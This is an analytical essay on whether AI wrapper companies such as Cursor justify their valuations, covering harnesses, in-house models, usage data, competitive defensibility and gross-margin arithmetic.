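# Are AI wrapper companies worth their valuations? Defensibility, margins and switching costs

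## What wrapper companies are and how they are priced

An AI wrapper company sells software whose main capability comes from AI models that other companies own. These are foundation models, which are large general-purpose systems such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series. Companies that sell access to their own foundation models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are model suppliers. A wrapper company buys that access, builds a product around it for programmers, lawyers or people with long documents to read, and charges for the product.

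"Wrapper" is usually an insult. Darren Mowry, the Google vice-president who leads its work with startups, warned that the industry had lost patience with companies that put "very thin intellectual property" around someone else's model, according to CRV's *What is an AI wrapper*. Investors have still paid very high prices for some of these companies, and it is hard to tell from outside which prices make sense.

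Coding assistants offer the most evidence, most of all Cursor, a program in which developers write and edit code with AI. SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models, bought Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion in stock in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November. *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026) explains that only the product's name changed, since Anysphere still exists as a subsidiary and the app still offers other suppliers' models. The app also keeps the agent software that made it popular, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026). Most of the evidence about the business predates the new name, so "Cursor" here means both the company and the product. Cursor is an awkward example of a wrapper company now that a model supplier owns it, but its record before August 2026 is that of an independent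 one.

### Following one request

Suppose a developer at a small firm asks Cursor to add a password-reset page to the firm's website. The model has no knowledge of the website, so Cursor first searches the firm's code for the relevant files, perhaps the login page and the part that sends email. It combines these with the request, some standing instructions, and a list of tools the model can call on, such as opening a file or running a test. The software that does all this is called the harness. It sends the combined material to a supplier's model through an API, a paid connection that lets one company's software send requests to another's model.

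The model returns text, which can include new code and calls for tools, for example to open a file missing from the bundle. The harness carries out each call, adds the result and sends everything back to the model. This loop may run a few times or a few hundred times before the page works, and the developer then accepts or rejects the changes. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, described this layer of software in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published in December 2025. He wrote that an application like Cursor chooses the context, strings many model calls together while balancing cost against performance, gives the user a suitable interface, and lets the user set how much the AI may do on its own.

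The supplier charges for every pass by the token, a small unit of text equal to roughly three quarters of a word in English. Output tokens cost more than input tokens. Prices vary by model, but suppose one costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. If the password page takes ten passes, each with 40,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the total is $2.30.

The developer instead pays a subscription, which was $20 a month on Cursor's Pro plan in 2025. At the invented price, nine such pages a month would cost Cursor more than that subscription brings in, unless the plan meters use, as Cursor's has since July 2025. So Cursor's revenue from each customer is largely fixed, while its payments to the supplier grow with every request. The supplier in turn pays for chips and data centres. Wreflection's *Wrapping My Head Around AI Wrappers* quotes Aravind Srinivas, who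 runs the AI search company Perplexity, arguing in defence of wrappers that by the same logic OpenAI is a wrapper around Nvidia and Microsoft's cloud.

A wrapper company can avoid paying its supplier for some requests by using an in-house model, which it trains itself. It then pays for computing power instead of tokens. The company can start from an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that others can run and modify them. Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 on Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When the SpaceX purchase closed, Cursor told customers that access to SpaceX's computers would let it build stronger models that also cost less to run.

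Model suppliers sell finished applications as well as access to their models. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do much the same job as Cursor, so the companies that supply Cursor with models are also trying to win its customers. Their supply contracts with Cursor can also end. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI announced that it intended to wind one down.

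### Thin wrappers and thick ones

CommandBar's *GPT wrapper* describes how to build a wrapper in less than a day. The product is a browser extension that inserts the user's writing request into a fixed prompt for a good, concise answer and sends it to OpenAI. Connecting the extension to the API takes half an hour, and publishing it takes another half hour. The builder then searches a launch site for writing assistants and finds a great many already there.

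That is close to the thin end of the range, where the company adds little to the model. Cursor, close to the thick end, reads an entire code repository, edits files, reverses its own changes and runs several agents, and its maker also trains models. Most wrapper companies fall somewhere between, and there is no agreed point at which thin becomes thick. CRV's *AI Native vs. AI Wrapper* argues that a wrapper becomes fragile when it adds so little that the model supplier can easily provide the same thing. On this view, the engineering hours behind a product matter less than how much of its usefulness would remain if ChatGPT or Claude gained a similar function. Access to the models does not separate the companies, since CRV's *AI Applications* points out that Cursor and Jasper, a writing tool whose revenue collapsed as ChatGPT improved, used the same APIs.

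Wreflection instead distinguishes features from products. A feature does one narrow thing inside a larger job, while a product takes the customer through the whole job. Its example of a feature is an app for asking questions about a PDF. Such apps spread quickly in the early days of ChatGPT, when users could not yet upload documents to it. But the app does not write or edit documents, it usually collects no data that others lack, and it does not improve with use. It fits better inside a document viewer or a chatbot, and once the suppliers built it in, the separate app became redundant. A two-person team may still have earned good money in the meantime, but an investor who paid for ten years of growth would have had a poor return.

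Being a product is not enough either, because the size of the market matters. Wreflection estimates that software developers made up about 30% of the workforce at the five most valuable listed companies in October 2025, and any supplier is likely to compete for a market like that. An app that records users' dreams each morning and looks for patterns over months is also a complete product, but its market may be small enough for suppliers to ignore. A market that small can't support a valuation in the billions, so a wrapper company with a very high valuation is almost always in a market its suppliers also want.

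### Defensibility

Defensibility is a company's ability to keep earning profits when rivals and suppliers try to take them. Gaining customers by selling below cost does not show defensibility, because those sales lose money. Even a wrapper company that beat every competing wrapper could lose all its profit if its supplier raised prices enough.

Fast growth is weak evidence of defensibility. Next Big Teng's *The State of AI 2025* describes a class of AI startups that reach $100 million in annual recurring revenue within about a year of starting to sell. It warns that adoption this fast may mean switching costs are low, so customers could leave as quickly as they came.

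The most common framework for defensibility comes from Hamilton Helmer's *7 Powers* (2016). Helmer reserves the word "power" for conditions that could give a company persistently better returns even against committed and competent competitors. According to the notes in *Seven Powers Hamilton Helmer* (2019), power requires both a benefit, which improves the company's cash flow through lower costs, higher prices or less need for investment, and a barrier, which stops others from obtaining the same benefit. A clever harness that a rival can reproduce in three months provides a benefit but no barrier.

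Helmer lists seven sources of power. The definitions below follow the summaries in Goodbooks' *7 Powers*, *7 Powers Hamilton Helmer* and *Lessons from Hamilton Helmer*, but how they apply to wrappers is partly inference.

- Scale economies exist where the cost of each unit falls as volume rises. A wrapper company would have them in the harness, whose development cost it can spread over more customers, though hardly in tokens, since every further request adds to the bill.
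- Network economies exist where a product becomes more valuable to each user as others join. For a wrapper this would mean that a team gets more from the tool because colleagues and outside partners work in it too, which is not true of a developer using it alone.
- Counter-positioning is a newcomer's use of a business model that established companies are reluctant to copy because copying would hurt their existing business. A wrapper can offer several suppliers' models side by side, which a supplier with its own model to sell has reason to avoid.
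- Switching costs exist where customers expect to lose more by moving than they would gain. In a wrapper these would come from saved instructions, connections to other software, and the habits of a trained staff.
- Branding is buyers' lasting willingness to pay more for an objectively identical offering because of what they know of the seller's past. A wrapper has it only if customers would pay extra for its name when another tool gave the same answers, and SpaceX has just retired the name Cursor.
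- A cornered resource is preferential access, on attractive terms, to an asset that others want. For a wrapper the likeliest candidate is data on use, such as a record of which suggested edits developers kept and which they threw away.
- Process power is a way of organising work that gives lower costs or a better product and that rivals can match only through long effort. A wrapper company might have it in a practised routine for testing each new model and refitting the harness around it.

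In an interview quoted by Wreflection, Cursor co-founder Michael Truell compared the market to web search around 2000, when the better product won users, who generated data that improved the product. The comparison holds only if others cannot get similar data. Invisible Technologies, which sells AI services to businesses, notes that model suppliers see usage patterns across millions of users, and those with coding products can watch developers at work just as Cursor can.

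Usage data can also tie a wrapper company more closely to its supplier. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a supplier, a company that adapts the supplier's AI model for users, and a second supplier that arrives later. As the adapting company learns the first AI model's strengths and failures, further work on it becomes cheaper, but some of this knowledge is useless on any other. The paper gives the example of coding assistants: records of accepted and rejected suggestions help a company tune its routines to one family of models, but make it more work to recalibrate them for an unfamiliar one. In the paper's mathematical model, if the learning effect is strong enough, the supplier charges a low fee at first to encourage this dependence and recovers the money later. So although a wrapper company is protected by the switching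 costs its customers bear, the ones it bears itself protect its supplier.

Very few wrapper companies have any of the seven at the outset. In *What if there is no moat* ("moat" is investors' slang for defensibility), the investor Tomasz Tunguz argues that this is normal for applications. Salesforce had worse technology than its rival Siebel in 1999 but won through sales effort, brand and a ten-year head start in cloud software. Scale, brand and switching costs take time and customers to build, so Tunguz thinks an honest founder should say the company is still building its moat. The investor Elad Gil also writes in *Defensibility & Competition* that the vast majority of startups have to add defensibility as they go.

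This seems right as history, but it is hard to base a price on it, because most of a young wrapper company's defensibility is still only predicted. The examples are companies that succeeded, and a buyer in the early years cannot easily tell them from the rest. Edison Group's *Seven strategic powers* makes a related criticism of Helmer's framework, that a power is hard to identify while events are still unfolding, and what looks like a network effect may be only the advantage of having been early.

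### Where the price comes from

Private companies have no stock market price, so their reported valuations usually come from the latest funding round, in which the company sells new shares to investors. If a company with 90 million shares sells 10 million more at $20 each, it raises $200 million. It now has 100 million shares, which at $20 each gives a reported valuation of $2 billion. The investors have bought a tenth of the company, and nobody has offered $2 billion for all of it. Cursor's $29.3 billion valuation in November 2025 came from a $2.3 billion round, in which investors bought about 8% of the shares.

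The reported valuation tends to overstate what a company is worth. Investors in these rounds normally buy preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything if the company sells for a low price. Founders and employees mostly hold ordinary shares, which are worth less because they lack that protection, but the usual calculation values both kinds at the preferred price. A company with several eager investors can also choose the most optimistic one. An acquisition is a stricter test of value because the buyer must pay for every share, but if it pays in its own stock, the value of that stock is also uncertain.

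To judge whether a valuation is high, buyers compare it with revenue. Young companies usually report a run rate, which is recent monthly revenue multiplied by twelve, and often call it annual recurring revenue, or ARR. If monthly revenue climbs evenly from $1 million in January to $10 million in December, the company takes in $66 million over the year, but its December run rate is $120 million. The run rate fairly describes the current pace, but it forecasts revenue only if customers stay, so it needs to be read alongside churn, the share of customers or revenue lost in a given period. The word "recurring" can also mislead when customers pay by use, since they can use less next month without cancelling.

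The revenue multiple is a company's valuation divided by its annual revenue or run rate. Cursor's run rate was about $3 billion in May 2026, so the $60 billion purchase price was about 20 times revenue. Multiples can be used to compare companies of different sizes, but they count every dollar of revenue equally, even though a wrapper company's revenue is rarely all of equal quality.

Revenue multiples need to be adjusted for gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, including model use. Suppose two companies each sell for 20 times revenue. The first keeps 80 cents of each dollar after direct costs, so its buyer pays 25 times gross profit. The second pays most of its revenue to a model supplier and keeps 30 cents, so its buyer pays about 67 times gross profit. Both companies still have to cover salaries, research and marketing out of gross profit.

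### Who ends up with the value

Every valuation of a wrapper company depends on whether model suppliers will absorb its product into their own, which is disputed. Nearly everyone who has written about this question has a stake in the answer. Model suppliers want developers to build on the assumption that models will keep improving, and the investment firms that defend applications own shares in the companies that make them.

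The argument that model suppliers will absorb wrapper products rests on the suppliers' advantages. A startup and OpenAI may build the same assistant on the same model, but OpenAI owns the model, sets the price and has the default app on millions of desktops. It can add functions to that app at any time and, as Invisible Technologies notes, pays no one else's margin. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2024 that many startups had built on the assumption that models would stop improving, and told them "we're going to steamroll you". Much the same happened to the PDF apps. In another case, a better interface failed to keep one customer. Wreflection's author preferred Cursor's design but ran out of Claude credits in the middle of a project and moved to Claude Code, at ten times the cost, to escape the limits.

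The opposing view is that value goes to whichever company has the customer relationship. GV's *Long Live the Wrapper* argues that wrappers own that relationship and can become users' default destination if they avoid becoming a mere feature. Acharya (2026), in *Notes on AI Apps in 2026*, adds that the model suppliers are overstretched, citing OpenAI's attempt to lead in consumer products, business products, models and hardware at once. Even in coding, where the suppliers concentrate, Acharya counts more than $1 billion of new startup revenue in 2025. Foundation Capital's *There will be no god model* points to leads between models that last only months, open-weight models that are catching up, and falling token prices. If several models are nearly as good as each other, a wrapper company can make its suppliers compete for its business.

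This last argument seems the strongest, but it proves less than its proponents want. Cheap, interchangeable models give suppliers less power over a wrapper company, but they help competing wrappers just as much, so the savings may go to customers as lower prices. Acharya's billion dollars is similarly limited evidence, since it is revenue and much of it may have gone to the suppliers. Karpathy expects suppliers to produce generally capable models and applications to turn them into specialists with private data and feedback from real work. That is plausible for some trades, but how the two would split the profit remains unclear.

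Shareholders can also profit from a sale, even if the dispute is never settled. Before SpaceX bought Cursor, Wreflection said that rapid growth might make a company like it attractive to a model builder that wanted customers immediately, even if the company had no lasting defence. A valuation can therefore rest on future profits or on the hope of a buyer, and an appraiser should know which one applies.

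### What an appraiser has to find out

The order matters, because most of the answers depend on earlier ones.

1. What does the company own, and what does it rent? Code, data, in-house models and customer contracts may belong to it, while the capability that customers pay for may belong to a supplier.
2. How much of each dollar of revenue is left after the cost of model use and other direct costs?
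3. How easily can customers leave, and how many of them do? A good margin on customers who are about to go is worth little.
4. What would happen to the product and the margin if a supplier cut off access or raised its prices?
5. Can the suppliers' own products do the same job, and can they do it at a price that the company could not survive?
6. What growth, margin and churn would the company need, and for how many years, to be worth what investors are paying?
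7. How does that price compare with what buyers of similar companies have paid, and what did those buyers get for it?

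## Finding out what the company owns and what it rents

An appraisal can start with an inventory. For a coding assistant, it has about seven entries: the editor, the code search, the autocomplete, the harness, the in-house models, the data on how people use the product, and the controls that large companies require before they buy. It helps to estimate how long a competent rival would need to build a substitute for each that customers would accept.

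How much of a product a rival could copy depends on the rival's resources, so it helps to assume a specific one, such as a company with thirty good engineers, the coding agents now on sale, and enough money to rent computers. This rival would not have to match every feature, since few customers use them all. But some parts of the product need things that engineers cannot produce on their own, such as a large number of users or an auditor's report.

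The time a competitor needs to copy a part also roughly limits what that part is worth. For instance, Cursor can keep a four-month lead in its harness only if it keeps spending on improvements. To justify its $29.3 billion valuation of November 2025, Cursor needed profits for much longer than four months.

This is a rough inventory for Cursor. The times are estimates for the thirty-engineer rival, and one could reasonably halve or double most of them.

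| Part | Cursor's own work | What comes from others | Rough time to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | Interface changes, windows for managing agents | VS Code, free from Microsoft | 1 to 3 months |
| Code search | Index and retrieval model | Standard search tools | 2 to 6 months |
| Autocomplete | Trained model | Users' responses | 6 to 12 months, and needs users |
| Harness | Prompts, tools, handling of context | Ideas and code from open-source agents | Days for a basic one, 2 to 4 months for a polished one |
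| In-house models | Further training | Open-weight base model, rented computers | 6 to 12 months and a large computing budget |
| Usage data | Records of accepted and rejected edits | Users' permission | Depends on winning users |
| Enterprise controls | Administration, sign-on, usage reports | Outside auditors | 9 to 18 months |

### The editor, the search and the autocomplete

Cursor began as a modified copy of Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's free editor. Microsoft publishes the core of VS Code under a licence that lets anyone change it and sell the result. Cursor therefore started with years of work on text editing and debugging already done, and developers could bring their settings with them. Several rivals, including Windsurf and Google's Antigravity, have done the same. But Microsoft reserves its extension marketplace and some of its own extensions for its own products, and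 in April 2025 its C and C++ extension stopped working in Cursor.

Code search selects the files the model receives. A plain text search finds exact words, so a search for "password" misses a file that only mentions "credentials". Semantic search compares meanings. A model turns each piece of code into a list of numbers, and the software retrieves the pieces whose numbers are closest to the question's. An engineer can build a basic version from standard components in a few weeks.

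Cursor trained its own retrieval model on records of agent sessions. If an agent opened nine files before it found the right one, the record shows which file the search should have returned first. In November 2025 Cursor reported that semantic search made agents' answers to questions about code 12.5% more accurate on average. Users kept only 0.3% more of the code that agents wrote, though the gain was 2.6% in projects with at least 1,000 files.

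Cursor's autocomplete, called Tab, suggests the next edit while the developer types. Cursor trains it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Here the score comes from how users respond. In a September 2025 post, Cursor gave a simplified version of the rule: an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion scores 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25 on average. Training therefore pushes the model to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%.

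Cursor said the new version of Tab, its autocomplete model, made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. The training method needs feedback on the current model, so Cursor had to release each new version and collect responses to it within about two hours. At the time, Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day. A rival could train a passable autocomplete model on public code in a few months, but it could not use this method until it had users of its own.

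### The Composer models

Composer is Cursor's line of in-house models for agent work, and the first came out in October 2025. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, tried that first model and found it notable mainly for its speed. Cursor said it was four times as fast as similarly intelligent models.

Composer 2 followed in March 2026. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company compared possible base models on internal tests, such as how well each predicted Cursor's own code, and chose Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. Cursor then trained it further on a large body of data, mostly code. Most of this training used sequences of 32,000 tokens, and a shorter phase extended them to 256,000 so that the model could handle long sessions.

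The second phase was reinforcement learning in simulated sessions rather than with live users. Cursor gave the model a coding task, let it make several attempts, and adjusted its parameters to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The simulation ran a copy of Cursor's production software, so the model trained with the tools it would have when customers used it. The score depended on more than whether the code worked. For example, Cursor penalised the model for creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. It also penalised longer work, on a curve that flattened as length increased, so a needless step lowered the score more on an easy task than on a hard one.

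Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2, but users found the name in an internal model identifier within days. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, then acknowledged that Composer 2 was built on Kimi. He said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model, and Cursor's training accounted for the rest. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the omission a miss.

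The one-quarter share of compute is weak evidence of how much of the model's ability came from Moonshot, because compute measures effort. Test scores are more informative. On CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions, Composer 2 scored 61.3% and Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0%. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, Composer 2 scored 61.7%, against the 50.8% that Moonshot reports for Kimi. But on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing real bugs, Composer 2 scored 73.7%, barely above the 73.0% that Moonshot reports. Cursor's training therefore seems to have added a great deal on work that resembles its customers' and very little on one standard test. Because CursorBench is internal, its answers stay out of other companies' training data, but outsiders can't check the result.

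Composer 2.5 came out on 18 May 2026, using the same Kimi checkpoint. According to *Model Drop* (2026), Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the total compute. If this figure and the earlier one count compute the same way, Cursor's training rose from three times the base model's compute to nearly six times. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents.

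By then Cursor was already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI unit, using ten times the total compute. In June it announced a model with more than 1.5 trillion parameters. On 8 July the two companies released Grok 4.5, which Cursor called its most powerful model and the first it had built for more than software engineering (Engadget, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, 2026). Grok 4.6 followed in August, two days before the purchase closed. Cursor kept Composer on its list of models, but the larger joint models now carry the Grok name.

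An in-house model can therefore be partly rented. Moonshot cannot take back the weights Cursor has already downloaded, which makes an open-weight base much safer than an API. But if Moonshot stopped publishing new weights, Cursor would need another base or the money to train its own. Cursor also relied on a hosting company, Fireworks AI, to run the model during reinforcement learning. Training from scratch with SpaceX replaced the dependence on Moonshot with dependence on SpaceX's computers, while the two companies were still separate. Anyone valuing Cursor in June 2026 should have asked who would own the joint model if the purchase fell through.

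Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin and bought the editor Windsurf in 2025, took much the same approach. It released its SWE-1.5 model in October 2025, the same week as the first Composer. Cognition started from an undisclosed open-source model, applied reinforcement learning in its own harness, and paid the chip company Cerebras to run the model at up to 950 tokens a second. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of software work, Cognition reported a score about three and a half points below that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of the best coding models.

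Two wrapper companies independently arrived at the same recipe and made similar claims about speed, which suggests the recipe is a poor barrier. The remaining barriers are the cost of computing and the quality of the practice tasks, and I expect well-funded rivals to overcome both within a year.

### How much of the result the harness explains

A company like Cursor does much of its engineering on the harness, and sellers often credit the harness with better results. Researchers can test this claim by running the same model in different harnesses and counting how many tasks the agent completes in each.

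The biggest differences appear when a harness suits a model badly. In December 2025, Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard team published *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, about a test in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's harness and 78% in Claude Code. But the older Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points lower in Claude Code than in the team's harness. The team was unsure why, and suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its newer models to Claude Code. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects similar cases, including one in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness designed for software work and 34% in a general one.

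Part of such a gap can come from how researchers connect the harness to the test. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 350 real software problems and varied only the adapter between harness and test. With a minimal adapter, the agent solved 19.3%, largely because the test software could not apply most of its edits to the code. With a full adapter, it solved 71.2%. Across seven properly connected harnesses, scores ranged from 62.9% to 73.1% on one model and from 38.5% to 62.8% on another.

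Other comparisons found smaller gaps. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and programming tasks. The best and worst harnesses were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart for nine of the models and 39.2 points apart for the tenth, a small Qwen model. A supplier's own harness had no reliable advantage. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 69.8 in OpenAI's Codex and 73.1 in the open-source OpenClaw. But the study ran each combination only once, and agents' results vary between runs.

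Liu and Han (2026) dealt with that problem in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by rerunning the same model in the same harness and using the difference between runs as a baseline. They ran seven models in Claude Code and two open-source harnesses, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. The last is close to a minimal harness, since it gives the model a single command-line tool and does nothing to manage a long conversation.

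On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning them with nothing changed. Changing the model altered 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 tasks in three runs with Claude Code as the harness, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. On about 445 easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points averaged over four models. Liu and Han also ran Claude Opus 5 in a Claude Code release from a year earlier, and it scored within one task of its result in the current release.

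There were exceptions in both directions. OpenCode trailed by eight to nine points on one Qwen model, apparently because it did not prompt the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. On a DeepSeek model, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. So a harness can matter a lot for some models, and a company that offers many models has to keep refitting its harness to each.

This is the best-designed of the experiments, and it suggests that the choice of model matters more than the choice between competent harnesses. Switching between competent harnesses usually changes a score by a few points, often no more than chance would, though a bad or badly fitted harness can halve it. The gap may also be narrowing as models improve. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compared Codex with a bare command-line harness and found that Codex had a 25% advantage with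 GPT-5, but only 4% with the later GPT-5.4.

Costs vary far more between harnesses than scores do. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks. Success rates differed by at most eight points, while the tokens used per solved task differed about fortyfold. Liu and Han found that costs differed by less than 10% on some models but by a factor of three to four on another. One reason is the fixed text a harness sends with every step, which came to 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. A harness that uses fewer tokens may be worth more to a wrapper company than one that solves slightly more tasks, because the company pays for the tokens.

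None of these experiments included Cursor, but its own technical report offers some limited evidence. For four rival models, the report lists the SWE-bench Multilingual score in Cursor's harness alongside the score the model's developer had announced. The score in Cursor's harness was lower every time, by two points for Claude Opus 4.6 and by eight for Kimi K2.5. These results don't show that Cursor's harness is better, but they don't show that it is worse either, because developers tend to announce results from favourable settings and Cursor gave the models a very short instruction.

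Benchmarks also don't measure everything a customer buys. In Cursor's report, the median CursorBench task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two of the public tests, and CursorBench's instructions are much shorter and vaguer. Developers also watch the agent, interrupt it, and review its edits. Cursor may well be better than mini-SWE-agent at all this, but a test that only counts solved tasks would not show it.

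A harness and a model trained for each other are harder to replace than either alone. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one harness's sessions lost as much as 29 points when run in another. This gives Cursor a reason to train Composer inside its own harness. But as the Princeton team pointed out, suppliers can also tune their models to their own products and leave other companies to adapt.

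### Whether usage data gives a growing advantage

Truell's comparison with web search holds only if usage data gives the company a growing advantage. To test that, an appraiser needs to know what data the company records, what it has improved with that data, and whether anyone else has the same data.

Cursor can see which suggestions a developer accepts, whether the code stays in the project, which files an agent opened before it found the right one, and whether the next message is a complaint. It cannot train on all of this, because customers can turn on a privacy mode that keeps their code out of training, and companies can require it for their whole staff. Cursor is therefore likely to get the least training data from its highest-paying customers.

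The data has clearly helped the autocomplete and the code search. Its effect on Composer is less clear, because Cursor trained Composer 2 in simulated sessions. Cursor learned from usage what kinds of task to simulate, but a rival could get a fair idea of that by asking developers. In March 2026 Cursor reported that it was also training Composer on real users' responses and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a test on live traffic, agents' edits stayed in users' code about 2% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by about 3%. These gains are worth having for a product with so many users, but a competitor could offset them by switching to a better model.

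Returns also diminish because a hundred times the data reduces statistical error only tenfold. If developers accept 30% of a certain kind of suggestion, a company can measure that rate to within about half a percentage point with 10,000 examples, and to within a twentieth of a point with a million. The smaller sample is already good enough for most decisions. At Tab's 2025 volume, a rival with one hundredth of Cursor's traffic would still have received four million requests a day. Extra data is worth more for rare cases, such as an unusual programming language or a very large codebase, where even Cursor may have few examples.

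Old data also loses value. The feedback loop behind Tab depends on responses to the current model, so a record of what users thought of last year's suggestions is of little use. Cursor has a flow of fresh responses, which is a weaker asset than a growing stockpile because it would shrink as soon as users left.

Model suppliers get much of the same data from their own coding products, and since late 2025 Anthropic has trained on coding sessions from consumer accounts whose owners allow it. Suppliers see less of what happens inside Cursor. They receive its requests, but their standard business terms rule out training on them by default, and developers keep or discard the code inside Cursor's editor. Cursor's clearest advantage is probably its data on the small edits people make while typing, which a terminal agent doesn't receive. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot is an older rival there, having offered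 autocomplete since 2021.

Truell seems to have changed his emphasis. In June 2026 the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reported, in *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型*, that he now saw scale as the only moat. He had a reason to say this, because he had just agreed to sell Cursor to SpaceX, which owns enormous data centres. But Cursor would have had less need of SpaceX's computers if usage data had been giving it a lead that widened by itself.

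### Open-source agents and the 2026 rewrite

The rival does not have to write its own harness. OpenCode, Goose, OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent are open source, and their scores in the experiments above are close to those of commercial products. An AI model can also do some of the work of improving a harness. Zheng and colleagues included an open-source harness that an AI model had revised automatically. With one of the models tested, the revised harness solved 65.7% of the problems, compared with 62.9% for the original, but it cost more than twice as much and was still seven points behind the best harness in the comparison.

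SpaceX had its own terminal agent before the purchase, the first product called Grok Build. According to the README of SpaceXAI's *Grok Build*, the repository contains the source code for both the interface and the software that runs the agent. In November 2026 SpaceX kept that interface but replaced the harness underneath with Cursor's, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). SpaceX may have switched because Cursor's harness was better, or because it wanted to maintain only one. Either way, it chose Cursor's harness over a working one of its own, which is modest evidence that a polished harness has some value beyond the free ones.

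The same announcement also gave evidence on how easily the product could be copied. SpaceX said that a small team of engineers, project managers and designers used the product's own agents to finish a rewrite in a few weeks, after first expecting it to take several months. *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026) describes the whole application as rewritten from scratch and three to ten times faster. AlternativeTo mentions only the interface for managing agents and a threefold gain in responsiveness. The narrower description is safer to rely on because the editor kept many of its original features.

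SpaceX sells coding agents, so it benefits from a story in which they do months of work in weeks. The team also had advantages an outsider would lack. It had a finished product to imitate, access to the old code and the product's servers, and knowledge from years of complaints about what users disliked. Still, anyone can buy the agents it used, and a rival can study Cursor's interface by buying a subscription. If the statement is even half true, the interface's code does little to keep competitors out, and an appraiser should not give a company much credit for the years its engineers spent writing it.

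Checking code may now take longer than writing it. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, calls verification the biggest bottleneck in AI-assisted development. Unlike a faulty button, a faulty permission check may go unnoticed until someone reads files they should not have. Competitors will therefore take longer to copy the parts of a product where mistakes are serious and hard to see than to copy its interface.

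Cursor's business plans include enterprise controls such as single sign-on, usage reports, and settings that restrict which models staff may use. Agents could write most of this quickly, but a large bank will also want an independent security report, which in the US is usually a SOC 2 Type II. That report covers how a company's controls worked over a period of typically three to twelve months, and the bank's own review comes after it. The delay gives Cursor some protection from new startups but almost none from Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft, which already sell to the same banks.

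## Calculating the gross margin

The parts a wrapper company rents appear in its accounts mainly as the cost of model use. For a subscription product,

gross margin = (price − model cost − other serving cost) / price

averaged over users. Other serving cost includes servers, payment fees and customer support. If customers pay different prices, the right average is total gross profit divided by total revenue. Averaging each customer's own margin would give a $20 subscription the same weight as a $200,000 contract.

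With ordinary software, extra use costs the seller almost nothing. A conventional code editor runs on the developer's own computer, and storing one more record in online software costs a tiny fraction of a cent. Running a language model takes far more computation, roughly two arithmetic operations per token for every parameter it uses. Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2, uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, so writing a 1,000-token answer takes about 64 trillion operations, and reading the input takes more. The wrapper company either rents chips for this work or pays a supplier that adds its own profit.

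A wrapper company that charges a flat price earns its lowest gross margin on its heaviest users. At an ordinary software company, heavy users are usually the best customers because they are the least likely to cancel.

### A worked example

Suppose a coding assistant charges $20 a month. In a typical month, 90% of subscribers use $6 of tokens each and 10% use $90 each, while other costs are $2 per subscriber. The average model cost is 0.9 × $6 + 0.1 × $90 = $14.40 per subscriber. Subtracting this and the $2 of other costs from the $20 leaves $3.60, a gross margin of 18%.

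| Case | Average model cost | Gross profit per subscriber | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $14.40 | $3.60 | 18% |
| Heavy users double their use | $23.40 | −$5.40 | −27% |
| Half of all use moves to an in-house model at a quarter of the cost | $9.00 | $9.00 | 45% |

In the second case, the company goes from a profit to a loss even though nine out of ten subscribers behave as before. In the third, half of the $14.40 stays the same and the other half falls from $7.20 to $1.80.

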